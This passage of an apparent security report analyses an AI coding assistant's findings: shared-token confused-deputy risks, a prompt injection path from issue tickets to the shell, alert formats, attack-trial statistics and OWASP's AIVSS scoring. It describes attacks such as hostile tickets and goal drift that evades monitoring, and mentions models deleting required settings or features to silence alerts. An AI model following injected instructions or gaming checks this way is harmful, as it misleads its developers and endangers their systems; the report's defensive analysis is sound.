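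*Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 servers on the public internet in July 2026 and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, a standard way for a user to grant software limited access without handing over a password. Some of these servers may check callers in another way, such as with a fixed key, so they aren't necessarily open to everyone. The 414 may also not be typical, because they are only the servers that could be found, confirmed and tested, out of more than 21,000 detectable ones. The study confirmed 640 servers, and 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared within three days between measurements. Each may have left behind tokens that nobody revoked, which is improper offboarding, though a scan from outside can't detect it.

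Vendors report much larger numbers. According to Aembit, the security company GitGuardian found nearly 29 million new secrets on public GitHub in 2025, and also found that 64% of the secrets exposed in 2022 were still valid in early 2026. These figures cover every kind of software, and both companies sell protection for credentials. The 64% figure is still relevant to E, because it suggests that many owners never revoke a leaked secret.

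### Authority that an agent borrows

The NHI list treats a credential as having fixed permissions that are either right or too broad. This works for a backup program, which does the same job every night for the same owner. But a coding assistant does different jobs for different people, so the right permissions depend on who is asking.

Suppose Ana may read repositories 1 and 2, and Ben may read only repository 3. The assistant serves both, so its token has to cover all three. A scanner that compares the token's permissions with the assistant's work would find nothing excessive. But if Ben asks about repository 1, the assistant can fetch code that he isn't allowed to see. This is the confused deputy problem again, with an ordinary colleague in place of the attacker. For each request, the assistant should have only the permissions that the user has and the task needs. Narrowing the shared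 token can't achieve this, so the company would have to issue a token for each request on behalf of the user, or check the user's rights before every fetch.

An agent can also work under a person's identity, which no OWASP entry covers. The tenth entry covers only the reverse, a person using a machine's account. Skills often run directly on a developer's computer, where, as Chen and colleagues explain, they inherit all the privileges of their host program, including access to stored cloud credentials. Any action they take will look like the developer's own.

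Permissions can also change during a session. A developer might let the assistant write to a repository for one correction, and the assistant might keep that permission for the rest of the session and use it to follow a hostile instruction in a later ticket. A scan before or after the session would show read-only access.

In ReversingLabs' *OWASP NHI Top 10*, Akhil Mittal also finds the list incomplete and suggests adding weaknesses specific to AI and to environments that exist too briefly for standard security checks. Cloud Security Alliance's *We Are Fixing the Wrong Problem in Non-Human Identity Security* goes further and blames the use of models designed for human users to govern autonomous systems. That criticism is fair for passwords and logins, but the example of Ana and Ben shows that an agent's permissions sometimes have to follow a human user's.

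Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) in OWASP's agentic list is meant to cover much of this. It includes agents that pass on their full permissions when a task needs only some of them, credentials that stay in an agent's memory after the task, and approvals that were valid when a workflow began but not when the agent acted. OWASP recommends limiting permissions to one task and checking again before each sensitive action. A scanner could therefore add ASI03 to E as a related label, while the developer uses the three NHI labels to find the repairs.

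ASI03 is difficult to detect from code. A static scanner can report that all users share one token, which makes abuse possible. To report that Ben obtained Ana's code, it would need a log of who made each request, what that person was allowed to do at the time and what the assistant did. If the log contains only the assistant's token, the company can't determine later who made a request, so it should record the user with every tool call from the start.

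## Explaining a finding to a developer: one prompt injection alert

Scanners can detect and label finding A, the path from ticket text to the shell, but a developer still has to understand the alert well enough to fix the problem. A line number, a category and standard advice are often enough for an ordinary flaw. For A, the developer also needs to know who can write the hostile text, what the assistant could do with it and how often the model followed it in tests. The usual alert format has no fields for these facts.

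### The fields of SARIF

OASIS, a standards body, designed SARIF (Static Analysis Results Interchange Format) so that companies could combine results from several scanners. The current version, 2.1.0, dates from 2020, before language models were common in software, and OASIS (2023) has since corrected it without releasing a new version.

In the code for A, line 1 fetches a ticket, line 2 sends it to the model and line 3 runs the reply in the shell. These are the main fields for such a result:

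| Field | What it holds | Value for A |
|---|---|---|
| `ruleId` | The scanner's rule | `model-output-to-shell` |
| `level` | Note, warning or error | `error` |
| `message.text` | A description of this result | "Ticket text can decide which shell command this line runs." |
| `locations` | The file and line | `reproduce.py`, line 3 |
| `codeFlows` | The steps of the data path | Line 1, line 2, line 3 |
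| `fixes` | Proposed edits to the code | A patch that restricts the command |

A developer who opens the alert on GitHub won't see the patch in its `fixes` field. GitHub's *SARIF support for code scanning* doesn't list `fixes` among the fields that the site uses, and *About SARIF output* doesn't list it among the fields that CodeQL writes. The scanner can describe a repair in the rule's help text, but every alert from that rule shows the same text. Anything specific to this alert has to go into the message, and GitHub shows only the first sentence of the message when space is short.

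GitHub also takes its estimate of precision from the rule, and its documentation lists the 0 to 10 severity score there too. A rule for model output that reaches a shell would therefore give the same score to an assistant in an empty container and to one that can read a repository token. In *SARIF 2.2 proposal*, adityasharad (2023) suggested making the score a proper field for both rules and individual results. Without such a field, a scanner can still set a different `level` for each result.

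The alert's location affects whether anyone sees A in time. GitHub shows an alert in a pull request check only if the pull request adds or edits every line that the alert identifies. Suppose the shell call is a year old and the prompt originally contained only text from the company's developers. A pull request then changes line 2 so that the prompt includes tickets. That change creates A, but the alert points to line 3, so it doesn't appear in the check. The team would have to find it in the repository's full list of alerts. Moving the alert to line 2 would fix this, but then two scanners might give different locations for A and the company's dashboard would count it twice.

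Other findings fit the format less well, because GitHub displays a result only if it has a location in a file. An alert for B, the poisoned tool description, could point to the configuration line that names the third party's server, but the write permissions in C may not appear in any file.

### What SARIF and the AIVSS report leave out

SARIF has a field for the scanner's version, which GitHub uses to tell whether results changed because of the scanner or the code. Results for A can also change because the supplier updated the model, but SARIF has no standard field for the model's version. It also has no standard fields for the number of attack trials, the number that succeeded or the agent's permissions. A scanner can add custom properties to a result, but GitHub ignores the ones it doesn't recognise.

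Version 0.8 of AIVSS, OWASP's draft severity score, includes its own report schema in Appendix A. The schema covers the agent in more detail but omits much of what a developer needs to fix the code.

| Information about A | SARIF, as GitHub displays it | AIVSS report |
|---|---|---|
| Line of code and data path | Yes | No field |
| What the agent can do | Only in the message | Ratings of 0, 0.5 or 1 for factors such as autonomy and access to tools |
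| Model version | Only in the message | No field, though there is one for the system's version |
| Trials and successes | Only in the message | No field, though one factor rates how much the agent's behaviour varies |
| Repair | General advice for the rule | No field, though one number reflects existing mitigations |

The developer can't tell from a rating of 1 for tool access that the tool is a shell or that the shell can read a token. A rating of 0.5 for variable behaviour could apply to an attack that works once in 100 attempts or to one that works every second time. An assessor could explain these details in the schema's text fields for a title and a description, but both are optional, so a report can satisfy the schema without an explanation of what is wrong.

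The schema also requires a number for how far attackers have developed an exploit. The default value means that a proof of concept, or working demonstration, exists. If a static scan finds A and the assessor keeps the default, the report will imply a demonstration that nobody has carried out.

AIVSS reports are mainly useful to people who compare risks across systems, so it would be a mistake to replace the SARIF alert with one. The company could produce both and give them the same finding ID.

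### A poor alert and a better one

This alert for A resembles many that developers receive:

> **Error: Prompt Injection (LLM01).** Untrusted input may manipulate the language model. Confidence: 0.90. Sanitise all input and instruct the model to ignore instructions in tickets.

The description is accurate, but it would fit almost any program that sends outside text to a model, and it doesn't mention the shell, which is what makes A serious. A developer could also read 0.90 as a 90% chance that an attack works. Agent Audit, for example, uses that number for how likely a finding is to be real. Even then it isn't a measured probability, since Zhang and colleagues set their confidence thresholds by experiment and not from a formal model. The suggested repair is the worst part, because a developer could add one sentence to the prompt, close the alert and leave the path open.

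A better alert would be longer but quicker to act on:

> **Text in an issue ticket can make the assistant run shell commands.** Line 1 of `reproduce.py` fetches an untrusted ticket, which anyone with an issue tracker account can write. Line 3 runs the model's reply in a shell that can read the repository token, and the code doesn't check the command first. In 20 runs with one hostile ticket, the assistant ran a harmless test command 3 times (15%, 95% interval 3% to 38%), using the 14 September 2026 model version. Confidence is high that the path from ticket to shell exists, but low in the exact success rate. The fix is to let the model choose from a fixed list of commands and to run them without a shell. A filter or a warning in the prompt doesn't close this alert. The alert is classified as CWE-78 and is related to CWE-1427, LLM10:2026 and LLM01:2026.

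The headline comes first because GitHub may cut off the rest. The alert describes the hostile ticket without quoting it because a developer may ask a coding assistant to fix the problem. If the alert quoted the ticket, the assistant would read the attack as part of its task. The full ticket can stay in a test record that only people open.

The alert could also show the repair as code. Suppose the company has decided that the assistant should be able to run tests when it investigates a bug:

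```python
COMMANDS = {
    "unit": ["pytest", "tests/unit"],
    "api": ["pytest", "tests/api"],
}
reply = model.invoke("Which tests cover this bug, unit or api? " + ticket)
subprocess.run(COMMANDS[reply.strip()])
```

If the model replies with anything other than "unit" or "api", Python stops with an error. A hostile ticket can now only make this code run the wrong set of tests. But the assistant also writes code, so a ticket might lead it to put a harmful command into a test file and then run that test. The tests should run in a container with no network access and no repository token.

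A scanner couldn't write this patch from the data path alone, because somebody has to decide which commands the assistant needs. It could suggest the structure and let the developer fill in the list of commands.

### Three successes in 20 trials

The attack succeeded in 3 of 20 trials, or 15%, but the true rate could be quite different because the sample is small. The exact 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with this result, is about 3% to 38%. If the true rate were at the lower end, 20 trials would produce three or more successes only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper end, they would produce three or fewer equally rarely. A developer who sees only "15%" in the alert can't tell that the attack might work more than one time in three.

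Zero successes would not prove that the assistant is safe. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success in 20 trials is (1 − *p*)²⁰. At a true rate of 5%, that chance is 36%, so more than a third of such tests would find nothing. Yet an attacker can file many tickets and needs only one to work. The highest rate that would still produce an empty result 5% of the time is

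1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%.

The alert should read "0 of 20 attempts succeeded, and rates up to about 14% remain plausible" rather than "not exploitable". The team would need 299 attempts without a success to lower that limit to 1%.

The same arithmetic shows why a team shouldn't use a small test to approve a new warning in the prompt. Suppose the attack works 3 times in 20 before the developer adds the warning and 0 times in 20 afterwards. Even if the warning had no effect, all three successes would fall in the first batch about 12% of the time. The test is therefore weak evidence that the warning helped, and another wording of the ticket might still get past the warning.

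It also matters whether the 20 trials used the same ticket or different ones. Running one ticket 20 times measures how reliably that ticket works, while running 20 different tickets once each gives an average, which could hide three tickets that work every time. An attacker would use the best ticket, so a tester should try several wordings, choose the most successful and run it again in a fresh batch. The first batch would overstate that wording's success rate, because luck partly determined which wording did best. The test record should also define success, because an assistant that proposed the command and stopped for approval behaved differently from one that ran it.

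The scanner should report A whenever the path exists and add test results as evidence. If it reported A only after a successful attack, the alert would appear and disappear at random. If each attack had a 15% chance of success, a nightly test of five attempts would find nothing on 44% of nights, and a dashboard might mark A as fixed each time.

### How developers respond to explanations

No published experiment appears to have tested how developers respond to alerts about prompt injection, poisoned tools or excessive agency. Evidence on how they respond to alerts about ordinary flaws is still relevant to A, since part of the alert concerns the familiar problem of untrusted text in a shell command.

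Earlier experiments studied code review. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), participants reviewed a code change, then learned that it contained a vulnerability and could look again. *Less is More* (2022) compared reviewers who received no security instructions, a general instruction, a checklist or a checklist tailored to the code. These experiments test whether developers find a flaw when prompted to consider security, but not how to explain a flaw that a scanner has already found.

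*Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes SAFE, a code editor plugin in which a language model explains a scanner's findings but doesn't look for new ones. In a first study, 20 students and professionals judged from screenshots whether reported flaws were real, using either Qodana, a conventional scanner, or a prototype of SAFE. Thirteen preferred the prototype, but it didn't significantly improve participants' judgements. It also sometimes explained false alarms as though they were real flaws, because its answers followed a fixed structure that assumed a flaw. The explanation of the prompt injection alert should therefore allow for the possibility that a list of permitted commands already blocks the attack.

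The researchers then redesigned SAFE. The new version puts a one-sentence summary at the top and keeps longer material behind a link. The model must look up the scanner's rule and read the code at both ends of the data path before it explains a finding. In a crossover experiment, 24 participants used both versions, in varying order and on different findings. Ten were software developers, and 14 of the 24 had never used a static scanner. Each participant had 15 minutes with each version to decide which of five findings were real and to propose repairs.

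| Measure | Earlier version | Redesign | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 46% | 53% | 0.59 |
| Correct repairs for real flaws | 19% | 41% | 0.069 |
| Minutes per finding | 5.1 | 4.7 | 0.21 |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 77.3 | 85.0 | 0.011 |

The *p* value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two versions were equally good. Only the gain in usability meets the usual threshold of 0.05. The odds of a better repair were 2.6 times as high with the redesign, an improvement large enough to matter if it is real. However, the interval runs from 0.93 to 7.09, so it includes 1, which would mean no difference.

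The verdicts are less encouraging. Excluding "unsure" answers, which the table counts as wrong, participants were right only 56% of the time with the earlier version and 63% with the redesign. Guessing would give 50%, since half of the ten findings were real. Participants recorded just 124 of 240 possible verdicts, mostly because time ran out, so the experiment couldn't have detected a modest improvement. The accuracy figures also combine two errors, dismissing a real flaw and believing a false alarm, so they don't show whether better explanations reduce wrong dismissals.

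Both versions used a language model, so comparing them doesn't show whether generated text is better than a good message written by the scanner's developers. The redesign also changed several things at once, though in interviews participants mostly credited the layout, including the short summary and fixed headings. A scanner could copy these features without a language model.

Trust in the tool's assessment hardly changed. Participants relied on their own reading of the code and valued the data path because it took them to the right lines quickly. With A, a developer can also confirm the path by reading the code, but the code doesn't show how the model will respond to a ticket. A test record that the developer can rerun would help show that.

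### Fixes written by language models

Some products offer a patch instead of an explanation. Johnson and colleagues mention GitHub's Copilot Autofix, which generates patches for CodeQL alerts, and a similar feature from Snyk. They object that a patch doesn't help a developer decide whether the finding is real. A poor patch can also hide a real finding.

*Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) defines a "fake fix" as a patch that passes the visible tests without removing the cause of the flaw. The researchers plan an experiment in which 60 freelance developers will repair some flaws by hand and others with a model's help. Hidden tests will then try other ways to exploit each flaw. In a pilot with eight PhD students, 8 of 16 assisted patches (50%) and 7 of 16 manual ones (44%) passed all the security tests. Both fake fixes came from people working by hand, contrary to what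 the researchers expected, but these numbers are far too small to be conclusive.

A developer, or a model, could make the alert's test pass by blocking the exact phrase in the hostile ticket. Tickets with different wording would expose this fake fix, so the scanner should keep some of them out of the alert and use them as hidden tests of the repair.

Developers can't be relied on to notice a bad fix. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers completed security tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. None produced a fully secure program in either condition, and many didn't realise their finished code was insecure. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) examined editors that suggest a developer's next change. After a run of correct suggestions, developers accepted 69% of the insecure ones. An "apply fix" button beside every alert could encourage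 the same habit, particularly if the first few patches are good. For A, the button should at least open the patch for review instead of committing it directly.

Coding models increasingly read scanner alerts. Developers who see many false alarms tend to ignore them, but *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that models tend to act on them. Between 39% and 52% of the working programs that the scanner flagged were judged secure, which means those flags were false alarms. In another test, a scanner flagged a network setting that the program needed. The models removed it in 79 of 83 cases, even though their instructions gave priority to the task. A server changed in this way can appear to work during development and fail only after deployment.

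If the company lets its assistant repair A, the alert should list what has to keep working, such as running the two test suites. Otherwise the assistant might close the alert by deleting the whole feature, which the developers had decided to keep.

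## Scoring severity: the OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System

A developer can learn from an alert exactly how ticket text reaches the shell and still not know how serious the vulnerability is. Scanners usually report severity as a CVSS score. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from the CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do.

Ken Huang announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. An earlier news item, *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (November 2025), gave 2026 as the expected year for version 1.0, but OWASP does not appear to have released any version after 0.8.

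### Why CVSS fits agents badly

The base score in CVSS version 4.0 comes from 11 metrics. Five describe how hard the attack is, for example whether the attacker needs an account. The other six describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability in the vulnerable system and in other systems.

OWASP illustrates the problem with an SQL injection flaw that scores 8.0. In a passive reporting tool, the flaw exposes a database, but an agent that can also interpret the data and send email could then email the data to a competitor. An assessor can record part of this difference in CVSS by rating the damage to every system the agent can reach. But CVSS has no metric for whether the agent acts without approval or remembers a planted instruction in later sessions.

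It also has no metric for how often an attack works. The closest is attack complexity, which has only two values, low and high. A ticket that fools the assistant 3 times in 20 could therefore get the same rating as one that fools it every time.

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) scored eight prompt injection attacks with an earlier version of CVSS. The scores ranged from 5.9 to 9.3, and five of the eight were Medium. The damage ratings hardly varied. All eight attacks had a high impact on integrity and no impact on availability, and seven had a low impact on confidentiality. These ratings describe an attack in isolation from any particular agent, so they leave out what the agent could do next.

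Assessors also disagree about CVSS scores. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) describes a vulnerability that was scored 8.1 by Huntr, a platform that pays people for finding bugs in AI software, and 3.5 by the US National Vulnerability Database. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a survey of 196 CVSS users that found their severity ratings highly subjective. AIVSS starts from the CVSS score, so it inherits any such disagreement.

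### The formula

The whole calculation fits on one line:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T) × M

The term 10 − CVSS is the gap between the CVSS score and the maximum. The agent's capabilities, *F*, determine how much of that gap to add to the CVSS score. *T* reflects how far attackers have developed an exploit, and *M* reduces the total if mitigations are in place.

*F* is the sum of ten factors, each a characteristic of the agent that the assessor rates 0, 0.5 or 1. A rating of 0.5 means the agent has the characteristic in a limited form.

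| Factor | Rated 0 | Rated 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts alone in production |
| Tools | Read-only tools or none | Broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud servers |
| Language | Only structured inputs control the agent | Plain-language prompts drive its plans and tool calls |
| Context | The agent ignores its surroundings | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions |
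| Non-determinism | The same input always gives the same result | Results vary widely and safeguards are weak |
| Opacity | Logs explain every action | Nobody can trace why the agent acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory lasts between sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | The agent can take on other roles as it runs |
| Multi-agent | The agent works alone | Many agents coordinate in complex ways |
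| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | The agent can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

*T* is 1.00 if attackers are exploiting the vulnerability, 0.97 if a working demonstration or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. *M* is 1.00 if mitigations are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong and tested under realistic conditions. The defaults are 0.97 for *T* and 1.00 for *M*. The assessor rounds the result to one decimal place and reads the severity from the same bands as CVSS: Low up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0.

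### Two examples in full

OWASP publishes ten worked examples, all with the default values of *T* and *M*. In one, a disgruntled employee with high privileges poisons the document store behind a company's public relations agent, which then leaks internal data. The CVSS score is 5.8, or Medium. The attack does serious damage to integrity, but it is complex and requires privileged access from inside the company's network. (In finding C, any employee can write to the index, so the attacker would need fewer privileges and the CVSS score should be higher.)

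The agent gets a full point for each of six factors: autonomy, language, context, opacity, persistence and self-modification. It gets half a point each for tools, non-determinism and multi-agent interaction, and nothing for identity. *F* is therefore 6 + 1.5 = 7.5.

- Gap: 10 − 5.8 = 4.2
- Uplift: 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.0555
- Score: (5.8 + 3.0555) × 1.00 = 8.8555, which rounds to 8.9 (High)

In the other example, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually shift the goal of a long-running online assistant until it gives inaccurate results without alerting the monitoring system. The flaw's CVSS score is much lower, at 2.1 (Low). The assistant gets a full point for language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification, half a point for autonomy and nothing for the other three factors, so *F* is 6.5.

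- Gap: 10 − 2.1 = 7.9
- Uplift: 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98095
- Score: (2.1 + 4.98095) × 1.00 = 7.08095, which rounds to 7.1 (High)

The arithmetic is correct in both examples, but some of the inputs are doubtful. Under the rubric, an agent gets a full point for self-modification only if it can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code. The public relations agent only retrieves a poisoned document. With no points for self-modification, it would score 8.4, which is still High. In the second example, the assistant's goal drifts, which better fits half a point. That change alone would lower its score to 6.7 and its severity to Medium.

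The CVSS score of 2.1 is questionable too. OWASP records active user interaction because the attacker has to hold a conversation with the assistant, but in CVSS the user interaction metric refers to a person other than the attacker. If OWASP had recorded no user interaction, the baseline would be higher and the example would show a smaller uplift.

### The other eight examples

| Example | What happens | CVSS | F | AIVSS |
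|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | Injected instructions lead an agent with coding tools to infect internal systems | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Access control violation | An agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session and uses them | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | A crafted message to a customer service agent disrupts the agents behind it | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Orchestration exploitation | An attacker takes over the agent that directs all the others | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
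| Identity impersonation | An attacker uses a deepfake and an agent to extort a chief executive | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Critical systems interaction | False data makes a water treatment agent shut off a city's supply | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Supply chain | A tampered open-source library takes over the host when the agent starts | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| Untraceability | A defect leaves gaps in the logs of agents running in parallel | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

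The water treatment example makes a good case for AIVSS, because few people would call the loss of a city's water a Medium problem. But the CVSS score is low partly because OWASP chose to rate the damage to systems beyond the agent as none, although the agent controls pumps and dosing equipment. Counting that equipment as separate systems would have raised the CVSS score without AIVSS.

The tool misuse example has the opposite problem, because it counts the same connections twice. It gets the highest CVSS ratings for damage to other systems because the agent is connected to internal development tools, and the agent then gets full points for tools and multi-agent interaction largely for the same reason. This matters little at 9.4, which is already close to the maximum of 10, but it could inflate a moderate score considerably.

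### Most findings end up near the top

Under CVSS, three of the ten examples are Critical, three are High, three are Medium and one is Low. Under AIVSS, seven are Critical and three are High. OWASP tells users to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so a team with these ten findings would have seven tied for top priority.

The examples are dramatic by design, and a real list of findings would probably include milder ones. Still, the formula itself produces high scores for capable agents. With *T* at 0.97 and *M* at 1, it becomes

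AIVSS = 0.97 × F + CVSS × (1 − 0.097 × F).

The first term depends only on the agent. When *F* is 7.5, that term is already 7.3, so every finding in the agent scores High or above. This table gives the lowest CVSS score that reaches each band, after rounding:

| F | CVSS needed for High | CVSS needed for Critical |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| 2.5 | 6.0 | 8.7 |
| 5.0 | 4.1 | 8.0 |
| 6.5 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
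| 7.5 | Any | 6.2 |
| 9.5 | Any | Any |

All ten example agents have an *F* of at least 6.5, and seven have at least 7.5. In the orchestration example, where *F* is 9.5, even a flaw that did no damage would be rated Critical. AIVSS distinguishes findings best in agents with few capabilities, although it is needed more for agents with many.

By contrast, evidence of real attacks hardly affects the score. If attackers began exploiting the goal manipulation flaw, its score would rise from 7.1 to 7.2. If nobody had demonstrated the attack, it would be 4.7. OWASP argues that a demonstration is nearly as dangerous as an attack in progress, because anyone can reuse a plain-text prompt injection and attackers can have agents turn a written description into a working exploit. That supports scoring demonstrated attacks highly, but a team with two demonstrated flaws would still want to know which one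 attackers are using today.

### The order often stays the same

If *F*, *T* and *M* are the same, a higher CVSS score never gives a lower AIVSS score. If a company rates its coding assistant once and applies those ratings to every finding, AIVSS will therefore rank the findings in the same order as CVSS, but the scores will be closer together. At an *F* of 7.5, for example, findings with CVSS scores of 4.0 and 8.0 get AIVSS scores of 8.4 and 9.5.

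It is unclear whether a company should rate the assistant once or separately for each finding. The rubric describes the agent's characteristics, which would be the same for every finding. But OWASP calls the uplift specific to each vulnerability, and its examples give no points for characteristics that play no part in the attack. The supply chain example gets 0 for language because the tampered library runs without reading any text. Rating each finding separately lets AIVSS change the order in which findings rank, but it requires ten more judgements per finding.

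In the ten examples, the uplift changes the CVSS order of only one pair of findings, although the examples involve ten different agents and OWASP says the uplift can "significantly reshuffle" findings. Cascading failures rises from 7.1 to 9.4 and overtakes identity impersonation, which rises from 7.4 to 9.3. Both new scores are Critical, so the change makes no difference under the rule about bands.

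### Mitigation below the floor

OWASP describes the CVSS score as the "baseline risk floor", but *M* can lower the final score below it. With strong mitigations, the tool misuse example drops from 9.9 to 6.6 (9.9238 × 0.67 = 6.6489), below its CVSS score of 9.4. Partial mitigations would lower it to 8.2.

A mitigated finding can reasonably score below its CVSS base score, which ignores the defences at a particular site. But *M* gives all findings with the same mitigation level the same discount, whatever the mitigation does. With strong mitigations, the highest possible score is 10 × 0.67 = 6.7, so a finding can't be rated above Medium. With partial mitigations, the limit is 8.3, so it can't be rated Critical. For a serious flaw, the choice between the three values of *M* therefore affects the severity band more than any of the ten factors does.

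An assessor can also count a single control twice. If the company requires a developer to approve every shell command, the assessor could lower the autonomy rating because of that requirement and then count it again as a mitigation.

### OWASP's replies

OWASP answers some of these objections in advance. It says the scores are ordinal, so they rank vulnerabilities without measuring how far apart they are. It tells users not to average scores or read anything into the difference between 9.4 and 9.7. A difference that crosses a severity boundary, such as 6.8 against 7.2, still matters.

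This advice about the output is sensible, but the formula adds the ten ratings together as if they were ordinary quantities, which assumes that half a point of autonomy is worth the same as half a point of opacity. Half a point on any factor changes the final score by (10 − CVSS) × 0.05 × *T* before mitigation. That is 0.03 for the tool misuse example but 0.38 for goal manipulation, which is nearly the difference between 6.8 and 7.2. Two scores may therefore fall in different bands because of one assessor's rating of one factor, while a larger difference within a band is ignored.

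OWASP calls the minimum *M* of 0.67 "a provisional anchor" and plans to adjust it when companies report how well their mitigations work. It argues that a minimum is needed because no mitigation can fully remove the risk an agent's capabilities add. That is plausible, but *M* reduces the whole score, not just the part that comes from those capabilities. Applying *M* only to that part would stop the final score from falling below the CVSS score, though the tool misuse example would then score 9.8 even with strong mitigations. More data won't settle which part of the score a mitigation should reduce.

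When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP recommends constraining the agent instead of concentrating on the flaw, for example by removing tools, shortening the agent's memory or requiring approval for more of its actions. In the goal manipulation example, limiting memory to one session would lower the score to 6.7. Reducing the flaw's CVSS score to zero would still leave a score of 6.3.

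That last number also shows a weakness in the formula, because an agent can't amplify a flaw that has no impact. If a patch removes the flaw, the team should close the finding whatever score the formula gives. The advice works best for problems such as prompt injection, where no complete patch exists and limits on the agent are already the main defence.

### Agreement between assessors

No published study appears to have tested version 0.8 with independent assessors or compared its scores with the harm that later occurred. The nearest test concerns version 0.5. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, used that version to score 48 threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, a Google system that lets agents pay for things on a user's behalf. Version 0.5 averaged the two parts of the score:

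AIVSS = (CVSS + F)/2 × T × M

One person made the original assessment. To test whether others would reach the same severity bands, eight people from universities and industry then each assessed 15 of the threats. They chose the CVSS metrics and the ten factor ratings, and the researchers calculated the scores.

Assessors should find it easier to agree in this study than in ordinary use, because Aviv and colleagues gave them two practice examples and tightened the rules for two factors. Under one of the tightened rules, an agent could get points for self-modification only if it could alter its own code, prompt, settings or policy while running. The self-modification ratings were doubtful in two examples above, which suggests that version 0.8 would benefit from the same rule. Even perfect agreement would show only that people apply the formula consistently, not that the threats it rates High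 are the most harmful.

Agreement under version 0.5 would not automatically carry over to version 0.8 either, because the new formula gives very different scores. Under version 0.5, only 8 of the 48 threats reached High in any type of deployment. One threat, the replay of a signed payment authorisation by a single agent, has a CVSS score of 8.9 and an *F* of 4.0. It scored 6.3 (Medium) under version 0.5, but the same inputs give 9.3 (Critical) under version 0.8. A scanner that reports an AIVSS score should therefore include the AIVSS version.

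The old formula would rate one of the ten published examples Critical, six High and three Medium. That spread is more useful, but averaging could pull a dangerous flaw far below its CVSS score just because the agent was simple. The supply chain example would drop from 9.3 to 7.7 without any mitigation. Version 0.8 fixed this by adding to the CVSS score instead of averaging, but this crowds scores at the top of the scale.

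OWASP offers one piece of evidence, a December 2025 survey that asked people to rank its ten categories of agent risk. It calls the results "an external validation signal", but the respondents were contributors to the project. They ranked access control violation first, followed closely by critical systems interaction and goal manipulation, with cascading failures near the bottom. In the worked examples, goal manipulation has the lowest score and cascading failures is Critical. One scenario can't represent a whole category, so this mismatch doesn't refute the formula, but the survey doesn't support it either.

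The average ranks were also close together, covering only 31% of the possible range. OWASP takes this as a sign that the risks depend on one another, but strong disagreement among contributors would also produce close averages.

### Practical objections and rival scores

In *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*, Westcott (2026) argues that only an agent's developers know it well enough to rate the ten factors, while the company that deploys it decides its permissions and the degree of oversight. This is a serious problem for bought products, but less so for an in-house coding assistant, where both groups work for the same company. Westcott leads threat research at Spektion, which sells monitoring of running software and doesn't use AIVSS for its own findings.

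Westcott also doubts that anyone can keep the scores current, since OWASP recommends a new assessment whenever a change may affect the agent's risk. He counted 555 releases of OpenAI's coding tool Codex between January and mid-July 2026. If 3% of them changed something relevant, a company would have had to score each finding about 17 times. The company could reduce the work by rating the agent once per change and reusing those ratings for every finding, but AIVSS could then no longer change the order of the findings.

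The AIVSS formula needs only a CVSS score, which a company can calculate for an in-house flaw, so Westcott is wrong to write that AIVSS needs a published CVE. If it did, it would be useless for all five findings in the coding assistant.

No other way of scoring severity has clearly better evidence for agents. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) scored the same set of threats to language model systems with CVSS 3.1 and with OWASP's general Risk Rating Methodology, which also considers the attacker's motive. Six threats were Critical under the OWASP method and none under CVSS. *CORTEX* (2025) argues that CVSS lacks modifiers for AI-specific risks and proposes another composite score for AI systems. An older system, MITRE's *CWSS v1.0*, scores weaknesses in code. Its documentation notes that source code scanners typically use their own scoring methods, so they can give the same weakness different scores.

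Established systems disagree just as much. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS with EPSS, SSVC and an exploitability index, and found almost no agreement beyond chance. A team therefore can't swap one for another and expect the same ranking. The disagreement doesn't show that any of the systems is wrong, because they measure different things.

The same caution applies to a queue that mixes ordinary flaws with flaws in agents. OWASP warns that AIVSS and CVSS scores aren't directly comparable, even though they share a scale and band names. AIVSS can raise a CVSS score of 6.2 to 9.0 for a flaw in a capable agent, so a dashboard that sorts by number would rank that flaw above a website flaw with a CVSS score of 8.5. The team should record the CVSS score and *F* separately beside each agent finding to show how much of the severity comes from the flaw and how much from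 the agent.

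## Deciding what to fix first: five findings in one coding assistant

The company still has to decide which of its five findings to repair first. The decision depends on how severe each flaw is, whether attackers already use it, who can reach it, what else they could reach from there and how much work the repair takes. Public data on attacks covers only published vulnerabilities, so the company has to gather its own evidence on findings A to E.

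### Forecasts, records and deadlines

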